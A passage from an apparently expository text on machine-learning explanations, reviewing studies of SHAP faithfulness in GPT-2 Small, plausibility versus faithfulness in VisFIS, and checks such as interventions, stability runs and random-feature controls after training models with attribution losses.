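The theorem assumes that training can produce models that rank debt and income in either order. Training on a ranking can break that assumption, because a loss that penalises every model ranking debt above income may prevent training from producing both orders. A single ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete, but the developer chose its order instead of learning it from the data. If the two features are nearly identical, the loss can reach zero while the predictions barely change, so a loss of zero is not evidence that income matters more.

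### SHAP values compared with interventions

Another way to test attributions is to change a feature inside a model and measure how the output changes. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this with GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the model's internal activity into many features, most of them inactive at any one time. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict from these features whether a film review is positive, and calculated SHAP values for the probes. They then changed one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured the shift in its preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful".

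Across 116 features, the size of the SHAP values correlated only weakly with the size of these effects, at 0.26 for a linear probe and 0.28 for a small neural network. SHAP values did not significantly predict the direction of the effects for either probe. For the neural network, SHAP and two gradient methods agreed much better with each other, with correlations from 0.42 to 0.80, so agreement between explainers is weak evidence that any of them is right.

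The failure on direction may come from the averaging. For the linear probe, a SHAP value is the feature's weight times the difference between its activation and the background average. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged these signed values over 2,000 sentences from the same source as the background. Positive and negative differences should nearly cancel, so the sign of the average is mostly due to chance. The probe's weights, which avoid this problem, had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effects. SHAP values for individual sentences did better than the averages on direction, but their correlations were only 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network among active features.

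In a second test, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences and checked whether attributions could identify the features whose activity had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.79 when they added emotional wording and 0.52 when they removed it.

These results cover one model, one layer and one task. The weak correlation shows that a developer who penalises a probe's SHAP values can't assume that the language model's reliance will change too. The SHAP values may still be accurate for the probe, since the interventions measure GPT-2 rather than the probe.

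### Plausible explanations and correct answers

An explanation can match human judgment (plausibility) without reflecting how the model reached its answer (faithfulness). *VisFIS* measures these separately on about 4 million predictions from its models, which answer questions about images. It measures plausibility by the rank correlation between the attributions and human annotations. For faithfulness, it checks whether the model stays confident when given only the features with the highest attributions, and whether confidence falls when those features are removed.

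Plausible explanations were associated with correct answers only when they were also faithful. Among the most faithful explanations, the chance of a correct answer was about 90 percent for the most plausible and 12.5 percent for the least plausible. Among the least faithful, plausibility was essentially unrelated to correctness. These are correlations, so they don't prove that better explanations caused better answers.

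Average plausibility was also a poor guide to accuracy. The full VisFIS method had the highest accuracy in the comparison of loss terms, but its explanations had an average rank correlation of 0.23 with the annotations, compared with 0.29 after ordinary training. Training with the alignment term alone raised the correlation to 0.37 but gave lower accuracy than the full method.

*VisFIS* also tests three measures of whether a model is "right for the right reasons". They check whether the model answers correctly from the important regions alone, keeps its answer when unimportant regions change, and becomes unsure when it sees only unimportant regions. If these measures capture good reasoning, they should help predict accuracy on questions with a different mix of types.

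Adding the three measures did not improve the prediction of accuracy on the shifted questions. Accuracy on ordinary test questions alone had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy on the shifted ones, and adding the measures lowered this to 0.852. The slight drop probably reflects overfitting, since the measures improved the fit a little on the models used to build the prediction. Adding the model's average confidence instead raised the correlation to 0.907, though this didn't help for LXMERT, the stronger model. *VisFIS* still describes the three properties as desirable in themselves but does not recommend them as measures of generalisation.

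### Checks after training

Models can be trained to give misleading attributions, so a low explanation loss should never be the only evidence.

The check that needs the least computation is to recalculate SHAP values with an estimator that training did not use. For the model at the start of this section, four model outputs are enough to calculate the true values of 5/6 and 1/2. This check detects errors in the approximation but not the problem in the three-row dataset, because every accurate estimator of marginal SHAP values would also return zero there.

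Running the estimator several times shows how much of a ranking is noise. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, took 50 examples from each of four datasets and explained each example 50 times without changing the model. They measured how far down the ranking the features' scores remained clearly separate. SHAP was generally steadier than LIME, and its values were almost identical from run to run on two of the datasets. On the other two, the scores of less important features overlapped more, so a loss or report that depends on their exact order needs more samples. Estimates that agree across runs can still be wrong, and this check doesn't measure how the ranking would change after retraining.

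Changing features and measuring the output tests reliance more directly. In the three-row dataset, changing $x_1$ from 0 to 1 while $x_2$ stays at 0 moves the output from −1 to 1, which exposes the reliance that SHAP missed. The new input also occurs in the data, so the result applies to a realistic case. Replacing a feature with a value that never occurs alongside the other features' values can be misleading. Changing suspect features together also helps, in case the model can use one in place of another.

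Random features provide a case where the right answer is almost known, since they contain no information about the target. Schwarzschild and colleagues added such features to their data to see whether PEAR had made explanations agree by making them uninformative. They counted how often at least one random feature appeared among the five with the largest attributions:

| Dataset and explainer | Ordinary training | PEAR, λ = 0.5 |
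|---|---|---|
| Electricity, LIME | 11.8% | 9.1% |
| Bank marketing, SmoothGrad | 43.1% | below 1% |

Five features picked by chance would include at least one of the random features more than 98 percent of the time, so PEAR hadn't reduced the explanations to noise. The test doesn't show whether the real features are in the right order. An overfitted network may also really use the random features, so the test doesn't show whether the explanations improved or the network relied less on those features.

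If the aim is to make a model work when a shortcut fails, the developer should test it on data where the shortcut fails. Other measures are a poor substitute. Ferreira and colleagues found no clear relationship between how plausible a model's attributions were and how well it classified reviews from new sources. Accuracy on the original data didn't predict this either. A shifted test set shows whether the model works under that shift, but a model can pass and still rely on a shortcut that the shift leaves intact. Random annotations are a useful control alongside such a test.
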